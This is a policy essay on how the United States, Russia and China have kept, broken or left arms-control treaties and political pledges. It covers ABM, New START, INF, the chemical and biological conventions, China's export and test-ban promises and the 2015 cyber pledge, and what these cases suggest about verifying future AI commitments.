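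In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, as the treaty permitted, because he wanted to build defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But during the notice period the two governments signed another treaty to cut nuclear forces, so the withdrawal did not end cooperation at once. It may have done more harm later. Russia has since developed new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and President Vladimir Putin has said that they are meant to counter American missile defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Putin may have wanted some of these weapons even without those defences.

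The United States left the Iran nuclear deal more abruptly. Iran had agreed in 2015 to limit its production of enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the main limits. On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced the withdrawal and restored the sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then exceeded them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

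In 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo argued that the United States still counted as a participant in the Iran nuclear deal and so could demand the return of international sanctions. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that his department's top arms-control official had told the Senate two years earlier that the withdrawal was complete. This might worry a partner more than a withdrawal alone, because the government was trying to keep its rights under an agreement after giving up its duties.

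The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Russia restricted these flights for years. It limited their length over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, and in September 2019 it refused to allow a flight over a military exercise. Ford says these violations led directly to the American withdrawal, which took effect in November 2020. The Federation of American Scientists saw the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to leave treaties. Both may be right, since a government that dislikes an agreement has more reason to take violations of it seriously. Russia left the treaty in 2021.

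### New START: suspended, then lapsed

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western attempts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. Russian officials said they would keep to the limits but stop exchanging data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they were still observing the limits, but each was much less able to check the other.

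In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did too. Trump said it sounded like a "good idea" but never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

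Negotiators reportedly discussed an unwritten understanding that would last six months. But Liang, Kimball and Flatoff report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said on 17 February, "I know of no such agreement". In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, Schneider (2026) defends Trump's refusal to extend the limits. Neither country broke a promise when the treaty ended, because it had always had a final date. But Russia has now made only a political pledge, which it can drop at will, and the United States has made none.

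On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Liang, 2026) reports that their statement contains no steps towards limits. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Kimball, 2026) adds that the three countries have been in a nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, with no tangible results on arms control. The stated American standard is much higher. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026), the department's under secretary for arms control, told the Senate in March that he had committed himself to seeking "verifiable and enforceable" agreements. Neither the Shenzhen statement nor the understanding on military AI that Bessent described the next day is verifiable or enforceable.

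### Promises that both sides carried out

The INF Treaty was a success at first. In the three years to mid-1991, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, with inspectors from the other side present. Russia's first known test of the 9M729, the missile that violated the treaty, came 17 years later.

Both countries also destroyed the chemical weapons they had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and finished in September 2017. The United States had declared about 28,000 tonnes and finished in July 2023. International inspectors verified the work. Both countries missed the final deadline of 2012, mostly because burning or neutralising nerve gas safely is slow and expensive. Chayes and Chayes thought this kind of delay deserved patience.

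But inspectors could confirm only the destruction of what Russia had declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia destroyed its last declared weapon, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a military Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy. He survived, but a British woman later died. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Ford notes that American officials had mentioned allegations of a new Russian nerve agent as early as 1993 and had found Russia's declarations incomplete in 2003 and 2005. On the American and British account, Russia secretly broke the treaty even though it destroyed its declared weapons, a large and visible part of its obligations.

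No treaty required the cuts announced in 1991 and 1992, and no inspectors verified them. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush said the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and destroy many of them. Gorbachev answered within days with similar pledges, and Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The pledges are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Russia's stock of short-range weapons fell from well over 10,000, by most estimates, to perhaps 2,000. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that Russia kept most of its promises.

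The exception is warheads for the Russian army's short-range missiles, which Russia had promised to eliminate. In 2020 the State Department assessed that Russia no longer felt bound by that promise. By then the United States was planning a new nuclear cruise missile for its navy, which the Federation of American Scientists considers a breach of the American side of the bargain.

Nobody could inspect whether these political pledges were kept, so they are the nearest precedent for most AI commitments, and an encouraging one. But they came at an unusually favourable moment. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and Moscow badly wanted to bring thousands of small, easily stolen warheads back under central control. The Americans wanted that just as much, and had little further use for nuclear artillery in Germany. It is hard to say how much the two governments would have done without the pledges.

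| Commitment | How it ended | How others found out | Timing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (Soviet Union) | Covert breach | An anthrax leak, then a defector | 17 years from signature to the defector | Partial admission in 1992, no full access |
| ABM Treaty, Krasnoyarsk radar (Soviet Union) | Covert breach | Satellite photographs | Found during construction, admitted six years later | The Soviets dismantled it |
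| INF Treaty, 9M729 missile (Russia) | Covert breach | Intelligence on flight tests | Six years from first test to public accusation | Deployment, then US exit in 2019 |
| Washington Naval Treaty (Japan) | Exit | Formal notice | Two years' notice | A naval arms race |
| ABM Treaty (United States) | Exit | Formal notice | Six months' notice | Russia dropped START II |
| Iran nuclear deal (United States) | Exit | Public announcement | No notice | Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
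| Open Skies (United States) | Exit | Formal notice | Six months' notice | Russia left in 2021 |
| New START (both) | Suspension by Russia, then lapse | Public announcement, fixed end date | Three years between the two | No legal limits on either side |
| INF Treaty, existing missiles (both) | Fulfilled | Inspectors watched | Three years | 2,692 missiles destroyed |
| Declared chemical weapons (both) | Fulfilled late | International inspectors watched | Five and eleven years after the final deadline | Dispute over undeclared Russian agents |
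| Cuts of 1991–92 (both) | Mostly fulfilled | Intelligence estimates only | More than a decade | Dispute over Russian army warheads |

### The American compliance report as a witness

Much of what outsiders know about Soviet and Russian breaches comes from the US government, which is not neutral. Since 1984 it has published its findings in a compliance report, which the law now requires the president to send to Congress every year. The April 2025 edition, apparently the latest public one, covers 2024. The State Department writes the report using evidence from the intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence must concur, and the department consults the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some findings appear only in secret annexes.

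The United States classifies arms-control conduct by legal status and by certainty. It calls an act a "violation" when it has determined that the act is contrary to a binding treaty, and a "compliance concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain. For political pledges it uses the word "adherence" instead of "compliance", so Russia's conduct under the 1991–92 pledges could raise an adherence concern but could not be a violation. Nearly all AI commitments would also be classified under adherence.

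The 2025 edition reports that the United States itself was "in compliance with all of its obligations" in 2024. This may well be true, but the method favours a country that tends to leave agreements, because lawful withdrawal is never a violation and a treaty the country has left no longer appears among its obligations. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the 2020 edition gave seven pages to Iran's nuclear activities and did not mention the deal that Washington had abandoned. The 2025 edition calls Russia's refusal to share New START data a violation and the American refusal "lawful countermeasures". The distinction has some basis, since Russia stopped first. Still, this source contains almost no information about how long American commitments last.

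Critics most often complain that the report makes accusations without evidence. The Federation of American Scientists made this complaint about the 2020 edition, which accused Russia of nuclear experiments that released some explosive energy. According to the next sentence of that edition, the United States did not know how many, "if any", of the more serious kind Russia had conducted in 2019. Any further detail was in a classified annex. In February 2026 DiNanno cited the finding about Russian tests in a speech and again "did not elaborate", according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Critics on the other side have complained that the department says too little. Dodge (2015), in *State Department Is Misleading Americans About Russia’s Treaty Violations*, accused it of leaving out known Russian violations.

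The report's history gives some support to both complaints. During the 1980s American officials suspected the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. Joint experiments from 1987 showed that it had not been cheating, by Ford's account. The report later erred in the opposite direction. Its 2010 to 2013 editions recorded no new issues under the INF Treaty, although Russia had been testing the 9M729 missile since 2008. The agencies may have needed the time to be sure, or officials may have preferred quiet diplomacy. Either way, an outsider who relied on the public text would have trusted Russia on this point for six years too long.

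American findings on Russian biological weapons have also changed. In 2005 Washington judged that Russia had an offensive programme. In 2010 it saw no sign that the work it knew of had a forbidden purpose, though it was unsure whether Russia had destroyed what it inherited. In 2020 it could not conclude that Russia had destroyed it. By 2025 it was again certain that Russia had an offensive programme. Over those twenty years, the intelligence, the wording and the politics in Washington may have changed more than the laboratories did. The State Department's report also had a separate chapter on the 1991–92 pledges in 2023, but not in 2025.

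An accusation in the report deserves some trust, because several agencies have to agree to it and earlier accusations about the radar and the Soviet biological weapons programme turned out to be right. It deserves more when other governments have seen the evidence or the accused state later confesses. The absence of an accusation is much weaker evidence that a state is complying.

### Do formal deals reward the cheat?

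In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that a formal limit holds back only the states that honour it. A rival can leave openly and build what it likes while its former partners are still organised around the limits, as Japan did, or stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. R Street expects both problems to be severe with AI, because a model's parameter count does not track its abilities and a compliant research programme looks the same as one that breaks the rules. It recommends that Washington talk to Beijing, set up crisis channels and develop voluntary norms, but sign no enforceable agreement.

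R Street attributes both failures to poor verification and to how little states lost by defecting, but this explanation does not fit the naval case very well. R Street itself names naval tonnage as the sort of measurable quantity that AI lacks. Japan's rivals could count battleships, and they had two years' notice of its withdrawal. Many gaps in the American fleet existed because Congress had not paid for all the ships the treaties allowed. From 1938 the remaining parties used an escape clause to build bigger battleships, and in 1940 Congress ordered a naval expansion of about 70%, which Japan could not match.

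R Street could have made a better argument from the same history. The United States had far more industry than Japan, so a ratio of five to three held back the country with more capacity to spare. Warships also take years to build, so Japan had a few years of relative strength, including December 1941. But Japan would have been relatively weaker without the treaty only if Congress had paid for a larger fleet in the 1920s, which seems doubtful.

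The biological case gives stronger evidence that a state can hide its cheating, but weaker evidence that it gains an advantage by doing so. The Soviet cheating was enormous, and for years other governments knew little of its scale. But President Richard Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. The United States therefore gave up nothing it wanted under the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union never used its biological arsenal in war and accidentally killed dozens of its own citizens, though other countries were still in more danger than they knew.

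R Street's account omits the commitments that were fulfilled, and including them makes the record look better. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Russia later violated the treaty, but by then the United States had had two decades without those missiles in Europe, and the treaty had never limited American cruise missiles on ships and aircraft. An undeclared stock of chemical weapons sufficient for an assassination is small compared with the 40,000 tonnes Russia destroyed, however serious it was for the people in Salisbury. In both cases, the honest party seems to have done better with a treaty that its rival partly broke than it would have without one.

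Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) bears on R Street's claim that AI cannot be checked. Baker studied how verification worked in three types of nuclear agreement, then asked what would carry over to AI systems that need thousands of specialised chips. Baker concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed, though they would be harder without it. The preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing private data, and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could extend quickly once they had the will.

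This weakens R Street's case against agreements on large-scale computing. It helps much less with a pledge about human approval of military decisions, since a weapon in the field needs few chips. Verification also does not stop a state from leaving an agreement, as the American exit from the Iran deal showed.

R Street's warning is most serious where a short head start would matter a great deal. Russia's lead with the 9M729 lasted years but did not change the balance of power much. If AI ever gave a state the kind of decisive advantage that Patell and Guest imagine, six months of undetected cheating or a well-timed exit could outweigh everything the agreement had achieved. A head start brings little or no advantage under an incident channel or a rule about nuclear launch, so a general objection to signing anything goes too far.

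R Street also assumes that the United States would be the party honouring the deal. A Chinese analyst could apply the same reasoning to the same cases to warn Beijing, since Washington left the ABM Treaty, the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and Open Skies.

### Whose record is it?

These histories are poor evidence of a nation's character, though people often treat them that way. With Putin dominant in Moscow throughout, Russia was secretly testing the 9M729 in the same years in which, by Ford's account, American officials consistently found it in compliance with New START. The Federation of American Scientists concluded in 2020 that Russia's cheating on some agreements does not show that it will cheat on all of them.

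Gorbachev's government is an even closer comparison. Within about a year, it admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal and denied that it had a biological weapons programme. The same leaders were in charge both times, and they wanted better relations with the West throughout. But American satellites had photographed the radar, and inspectors could watch the Soviets demolish it. The weapons laboratories looked like civilian ones, and the generals and scientists who ran them wanted to continue the work. The government's honesty seems to have depended a good deal on what the other side could already see.

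Ford argues instead that Moscow complies when relations are good and cheats when it sees the United States as an adversary. That fits the late 1980s and the years after 2004, but it does not explain why the Soviet germ programme continued throughout the thaw, or why Russia kept to New START's warhead limits long after relations had worsened. Russia had a strong reason to keep to those limits, because the treaty also capped American forces and Russia could not easily afford an arms race.

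American exits depend more on who is in office. Six presidents kept the ABM Treaty before the seventh left it. Barack Obama negotiated the Iran deal, and Donald Trump abandoned it. Joe Biden extended New START for five years within weeks of taking office, and Trump let it expire. But Biden did not rejoin Open Skies or the Iran deal. Because leaving is easy and hard to reverse, a single unsympathetic president can end a commitment that has to survive many elections.

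In these cases, Moscow typically cheated in secret, while Washington openly departed from its commitments. The contrast is probably real, since an American president would struggle to hide a banned weapons programme from Congress and the press for twenty years. But part of it comes from using the American compliance report as a source. Russian officials also accused the United States of violating the INF Treaty, saying that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Washington denied this and would be unlikely to uphold such a charge in its own report. Eleven famous cases are also too few, and too far from a random sample, to estimate how often either country breaks its commitments.

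The type of commitment looks like a better guide to whether an AI pledge will be kept than the country making it. A promise to keep a human approval step in a weapon's software is about as hard to check as the ban on biological weapons, and the people running the programme may have reasons to want the forbidden version. A cap on very large data centres is more like the Soviet radar case, because another government could refuse to conclude its next agreement until a breach was corrected. A later leader could withdraw from either commitment, and would not even have to give notice if the pledge were like the one Bessent described on television.

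## China's record on arms, missile exports and cyber espionage

China never joined the treaties that limited American and Russian missiles and warheads, but it has promised to stop selling certain weapons, to stop testing nuclear weapons, never to use them first, and not to steal foreign companies' secrets by hacking. Several of these promises are political pledges, and nobody can inspect China's compliance with them, so they resemble today's AI commitments more closely than New START did. Again, most accusations that China has broken its promises come from the US government, and Beijing denies nearly all of them.

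### Missile and nuclear exports

When China opened its economy after 1978, it told many ministries, including the one that ran the nuclear industry, to set up trading companies and earn more of their own money. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, writes that the government at first lacked "the motivation, the knowledge, and the legal authority" to control what these companies sold. The companies exported small research reactors to Iran. They even sold heavy water, which some reactors need, to India, which had fought a border war with China in 1962.

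Missile technology for Pakistan caused the longest dispute with Washington. Most of China's promises came as part of a bargain over American sanctions or trade:

| Years | What Washington did | What Beijing promised or enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Imposed sanctions over missile technology for Pakistan, then lifted them | A promise to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporters |
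| 1993–94 | Imposed sanctions over missile parts for Pakistan, then lifted them | A promise not to export ground-to-ground missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km |
| 1996 | Threatened sanctions over magnets for Pakistan's uranium centrifuges | A promise not to help nuclear plants that are closed to international inspectors |
| 1997–98 | Allowed American companies to sell China nuclear technology | A promise of no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and the first nuclear export regulations |
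| 2000 | Waived sanctions for past missile sales | A promise not to help any country develop missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons |
| 2001–02 | Imposed sanctions on a Chinese company over missile parts for Pakistan | A missile export law with a published list of controlled items |

Each round of promises in the table narrowed what China could sell, and China eventually adopted laws that its officials could enforce, although a sceptic can also read the table as a series of promises that Beijing made to get sanctions lifted and then broke. Later American accusations mostly concerned parts and machine tools, but China reportedly sold Saudi Arabia complete medium-range missiles in 2007. Washington was still sanctioning Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's missile programme in 2024.

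Beijing usually answers that it controls exports strictly and that the United States has no right to punish Chinese companies under American law. In 1993 it also said that the new sanctions left it no choice but to reconsider its promise, so it evidently regarded the promise as conditional. American accusations were not always right. That same year, the United States had a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, searched for chemical weapons ingredients bound for Iran, and the inspectors found none.

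Outsiders often could not tell whether the government had approved a sale or failed to stop it. Gallagher thinks China grew more careful about nuclear exports partly because its companies had more to lose from sanctions as they traded more with the West, and partly because its nuclear officials learned the usual rules at international meetings. Control over exports took about two decades to build, and it worked better for reactors, which are few and large, than for missile parts.

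### The nuclear test moratorium

China conducted its last announced nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. *Holding the line* (2026), a thirtieth-anniversary article in the state newspaper China Daily, praises China's moratorium on testing as a mixture of "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

China gave up something significant by promising to stop nuclear testing. It had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so Chinese designers had far less data to work from. According to Gallagher, experts from China's weapons laboratory and army told their colleagues that a ban would halve, or at least slow, the development of new warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* explains that China stopped testing later than the others because it first needed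 to perfect a warhead small enough for a mobile missile.

In 2019 the State Department expressed concern that China had "probably carried out" several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but it did not conclude that China had broken its word. American officials made the first direct accusation in February 2026, saying that China had set off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. (The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15,000 tons.) *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes the evidence. A station in Kazakhstan recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75, which the Americans consider a probable explosion. The test-ban treaty's organisation found two tiny events twelve seconds apart, but said that its network was built to detect blasts of about 500 tons or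 more and that these were far smaller. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

The Americans also say that China muffled the test by conducting it in an underground cavity, a method that test-ban negotiators had long argued about. In rock like that at Lop Nur, this might reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton test would look like one of 8 to 15 tons. The seismic data are therefore compatible with either a serious breach or no breach.

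Beijing calls the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests. The timing makes a pretext somewhat plausible, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a senior American official was citing the suspected Chinese tests to justify preparations. The State Department's public report of April 2025, released nearly five years after the alleged test, had identified no new problem with the moratorium. The accusation could still be true. In OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), an outside expert takes it seriously because Lop Nur has been very active and Washington may have secret intelligence.

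American officials told diplomats in Geneva that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada, according to Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Allowing them could have made China's denial more convincing, but an innocent state might also refuse, for the reasons that Coe and Vaynman describe. The treaty would permit on-site inspections only once it is in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. More recently, the two countries have discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea that China reportedly raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026).

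There is good evidence that China has kept the part of its promise that bans ordinary tests of new warheads, which others can observe. Nobody outside a few governments can judge whether it has kept the rest.

### Chemical and biological declarations

China was among the first members of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It declared a small past programme and former production plants, and international inspectors confirmed that it had destroyed or converted the plants. The United States now complains about China's research. In November 2024 it told the convention's members that it was worried about China's interest in toxins and in drugs that could serve as weapons. China says it complies fully with the convention.

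China's record on biological weapons is worse, at least in the American account. The State Department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s and turned anthrax, plague and other agents into weapons. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, so if the dates are right, it broke the treaty for several years. It has submitted the treaty's voluntary declaration every year since 1989 but has never mentioned such a programme, and it says it never had one.

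Yet the State Department lists China under compliance "concerns", whereas it says outright that Russia and North Korea are in violation. It admits that it lacks the information to determine whether China got rid of the old programme. It also complains that Chinese military hospitals and institutes are studying marine toxins and leaving this work out of the declarations. Such research can serve medicine or defence, so the omission is more suspicious than the work. China has filed its declarations on time for more than 35 years, but they have not settled whether it complies.

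### No first use

On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised that it would "at no time and under no circumstances", in the official English, be the first to use nuclear weapons. It has repeated the promise ever since. This record is weak evidence that China would keep the promise in a crisis, because it has not fought a war in which it would have been seriously tempted to use them first.

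Observers judge a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first by whether a state's forces, war plans and training are consistent with it. For decades China kept a small arsenal and stored most warheads apart from their missiles, which would have made it difficult for China to launch a surprise attack. Gallagher notes that the Soviet Union made a similar pledge in 1982 but did not change its war plans or training to match. Russia withdrew the pledge in 1993.

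China's nuclear posture has become less reassuring. By the American count, its stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads, and it has built hundreds of new missile silos. China broke no promise by doing this, since it never accepted a limit, and a larger force can still be meant only for retaliation. Chinese diplomats reply that the arsenal remains much smaller than America's. But a larger force on higher alert could also be used for a first strike, so China's no-first-use pledge now depends more on trust. Chinese experts have also publicly debated whether the pledge would still apply if conventional weapons destroyed China's nuclear forces.

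### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for an AI promise is a promise about software, which Xi and President Barack Obama announced on 25 September 2015. They said neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. No inspectors checked compliance, and most of the public evidence about it came from security firms that victims had hired.

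The narrow wording left both countries free to hack each other's governments and armed forces, because Washington wanted to keep its own right to do so, as The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018) points out. The word "knowingly" excused a government that did not know what its hackers were doing. Because the agreement covered only theft with a commercial motive, an investigator who caught a Chinese officer copying a navigation program also had to find out whether the program later went to a missile designer or a car maker. In December 2015 the two governments added guidelines for requesting help with cybercrime, a plan for joint exercises and a hotline much like the channel they now plan for AI incidents.

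Pressure on Beijing had been building for years. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published evidence that a Chinese army unit had spent years stealing from foreign companies. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five army officers with economic espionage. In August 2015, weeks before Xi was due in Washington, newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

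FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) is the main source for what happened next. The firm examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on networks in the United States and 80 elsewhere. Its chart of active break-ins starts at more than 60 a month in February 2013. In *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016), Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had doubted the pledge, read the same chart as showing 60 to 70 a month in 2014 and fewer than ten from the autumn of 2015. News reports put the fall at 90% in two years.

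The chart must include the same break-in in each month that it continued, because five months at 60 would already exceed the total of 262. The fall could therefore partly reflect victims removing intruders sooner. FireEye also saw only the break-ins visible through its customers and products.

More importantly, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye concluded that the pledge was part of a longer change.

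| Explanation for the fall | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge | Detected break-ins stayed low afterwards | The fall began more than a year earlier |
| American pressure | The fall began soon after the charges against the officers, and break-ins dropped again before Xi's visit | The officers were out of reach, and the threatened sanctions never came |
| Military reorganisation | Xi was centralising hacking and punishing officers who used state resources for private business | The main reorganisation came only on 31 December 2015 |
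| Better concealment | One group replaced its tools after researchers exposed them | Other groups carried on with old tools, and FireEye saw no coordinated change |

Concealment is the hardest of these to rule out, because a group that hid perfectly would not appear in the data. Goldsmith suggests that pressure and reorganisation worked together. On this account, some army hackers were probably stealing secrets on the side for money, and Xi learned which ones when the United States exposed them. He then stopped them for his own reasons. If so, Washington helped Xi control his army more than it coerced him.

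FireEye reports a combined decline across the United States and 25 other countries. Separate figures for the other countries would help to test the pledge's effect. If break-ins fell as fast in countries that had no such agreement with Beijing, something other than the pledge was probably responsible.

### Did China break it?

FireEye saw 13 groups break into the networks of companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group was inside an American aerospace company's network within weeks of the announcement. Another collected files on navigation software at an American technology company. In most of these cases FireEye did not see data leave the network, and some of the targets had military value, so none was a clear breach of the commitment.

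American officials became more certain in 2018. In March the US Trade Representative's office found that China was still hacking American firms for commercial secrets. In July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's conduct, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018). In November the trade office reported that the thefts had become more frequent and sophisticated, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. The office was making the case for tariffs, so it had a reason to find a breach. In December American prosecutors charged two hackers whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with stealing from dozens of companies, and Britain joined the United States in saying that China had broken its commitments. China denied any role, and often replies that it is itself a major victim of hacking.

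Most likely, the pledge prolonged a decline in commercial hacking that had other causes, and the hacking then recovered under a civilian spy agency as relations with Washington worsened. If so, the pledge helped produce perhaps two quieter years. That has some value, but the evidence does not show how much of the lull was due to the pledge.

Most AI promises would be harder to check than this one. A company whose designs are stolen has logs, a reason to investigate and money to hire an expert. If an army removes the human approval step from a drone, no private firm loses anything, so none has a reason to investigate.

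### Would China sign in order to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that the answer is plainly yes. Their article, for the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". The case rests on five premises:

1. The United States and China want incompatible world orders, and AI is a means for either to get its way.
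2. China habitually takes the benefits of agreements and evades the obligations.
3. American law would make Americans obey an AI treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese organisations did not.
4. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains if everyone slows down.
5. Nobody could verify such a treaty, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon.

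They conclude that the United States should refuse to negotiate and should instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to American models.

The conflict of aims is real, but it doesn't rule out compliance. Washington and Moscow were also enemies, and they still carried out the INF Treaty's cuts. Dodge and Hochberg say China will join an agreement only if its leaders expect a comparative advantage. The test ban is a counterexample, because it kept China's weapon designers far behind America's.

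Dodge and Hochberg cite trade agreements, where the complaint is common, as evidence that China habitually evades its commitments. China's arms record is more mixed. It repeatedly evaded its missile promises, may have hidden a biological programme and probably went back to commercial hacking, but it has also gone thirty years without a nuclear test large enough for everyone to detect. It stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 24 years and still refuses talks on the size of its arsenal, as Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported before the Beijing summit. This reluctance is evidence against the idea that China signs agreements in order to cheat on them. A defender of Dodge and Hochberg could answer that China refuses limits with inspectors and offers promises without them. That is partly true, and it is a good reason to discount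 promises made without inspections, but China did accept inspections of its chemical industry.

The premise about law is strongest for a treaty that Congress turns into statute, but it is weak for the political pledges governments are making on AI, because no American court would enforce them. Dodge and Hochberg also attribute more control to the Communist Party than the record supports. Beijing took about twenty years to bring its exporters under control, and FireEye found that suspected Chinese hackers included army units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, with differing degrees of state direction. Some Chinese breaches of an AI agreement would probably happen because Beijing failed to control those responsible, although that might not matter to the victims.

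The point about China being behind is plausible, but it weakens the conclusion. If a general slowdown helps the country in second place, China has a reason to want an agreement that both sides keep. It would gain still more by cheating, but large-scale cheating requires advanced chips, which China is short of.

On verification, Dodge and Hochberg are right about what a model is used for, and the problem is the one that Vaynman and Volpe describe. They go too far when they add that computing power cannot be inspected or capped. Their own policy depends on knowing where advanced chips go, and they admit that smugglers and cloud services already get around the controls. If governments can track chips well enough to deny them to China, they can probably track them well enough to check some limits. (By the authors' own account, the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the article that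 contains this premise.)

In November 2025 the American AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and had breached about four of them. The disclosure came shortly after China's premier had proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. The attacks are good evidence that Chinese hacking continues. Whether they broke the 2015 pledge depends on what the hackers wanted the data for.

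The argument lacks evidence of intent. Dodge and Hochberg infer from China's interests and political system that it plans to cheat, but the same inference would have predicted a Chinese nuclear test programme in the 2000s.

### Cooperation when others seemed to be moving

Gallagher, by contrast, argues that China cooperates when its leaders believe the other nuclear powers are moving towards its own ideas of security, and pulls back when its leaders are disappointed. China puts more weight on broad declarations of intent, and the United States on numbers and inspections, so each tends to see the other's proposals as insincere.

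The early 1990s fit well. Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals and took short-range nuclear weapons off their ships, and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston made a rare advance prediction about the test ban. On evidence up to autumn 1995, he expected China to cooperate just enough to look good, and to refuse a ban in 1996 that cut short its own testing programme. Instead, China dropped several demands in the last year of talks and signed on time. Then American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, the US Senate rejected the test ban that October, and President George W. Bush later withdrew from the ABM Treaty. China kept its testing moratorium but made no further concession as large.

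Other parts of the record fit Gallagher's theory less well. China published its missile export law in 2002 and joined the main group of nuclear suppliers in 2004, when by her account it was badly disappointed in Washington. Those steps look more like responses to sanctions and the needs of trade. The fall in hacking also followed threats rather than reassurance. Gallagher wrote in 2019 that China had not yet begun a major nuclear build-up, but it has since roughly tripled its arsenal. She could attribute this to American missile defences, which she had warned about, but a theory that explains both restraint and expansion after the fact is not much help in predicting either.

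Reassurance seems to explain what China is willing to sign. Penalties and the chance of exposure explain more of what it did afterwards.

### What to expect of a Chinese AI pledge

The record is only a handful of cases, most of them in dispute, but it supports different expectations for different promises.

China would probably keep a promise not to do something conspicuous, as it has with large nuclear tests. Getting it to make the promise would be harder. Exceeding a cap on the computing power of the largest data centres would be conspicuous enough, but Beijing has long insisted that the countries with the most weapons cut first, and it would probably say the same about chips. If China did accept such a cap while it was behind in chips, its commitment would be more credible than most.

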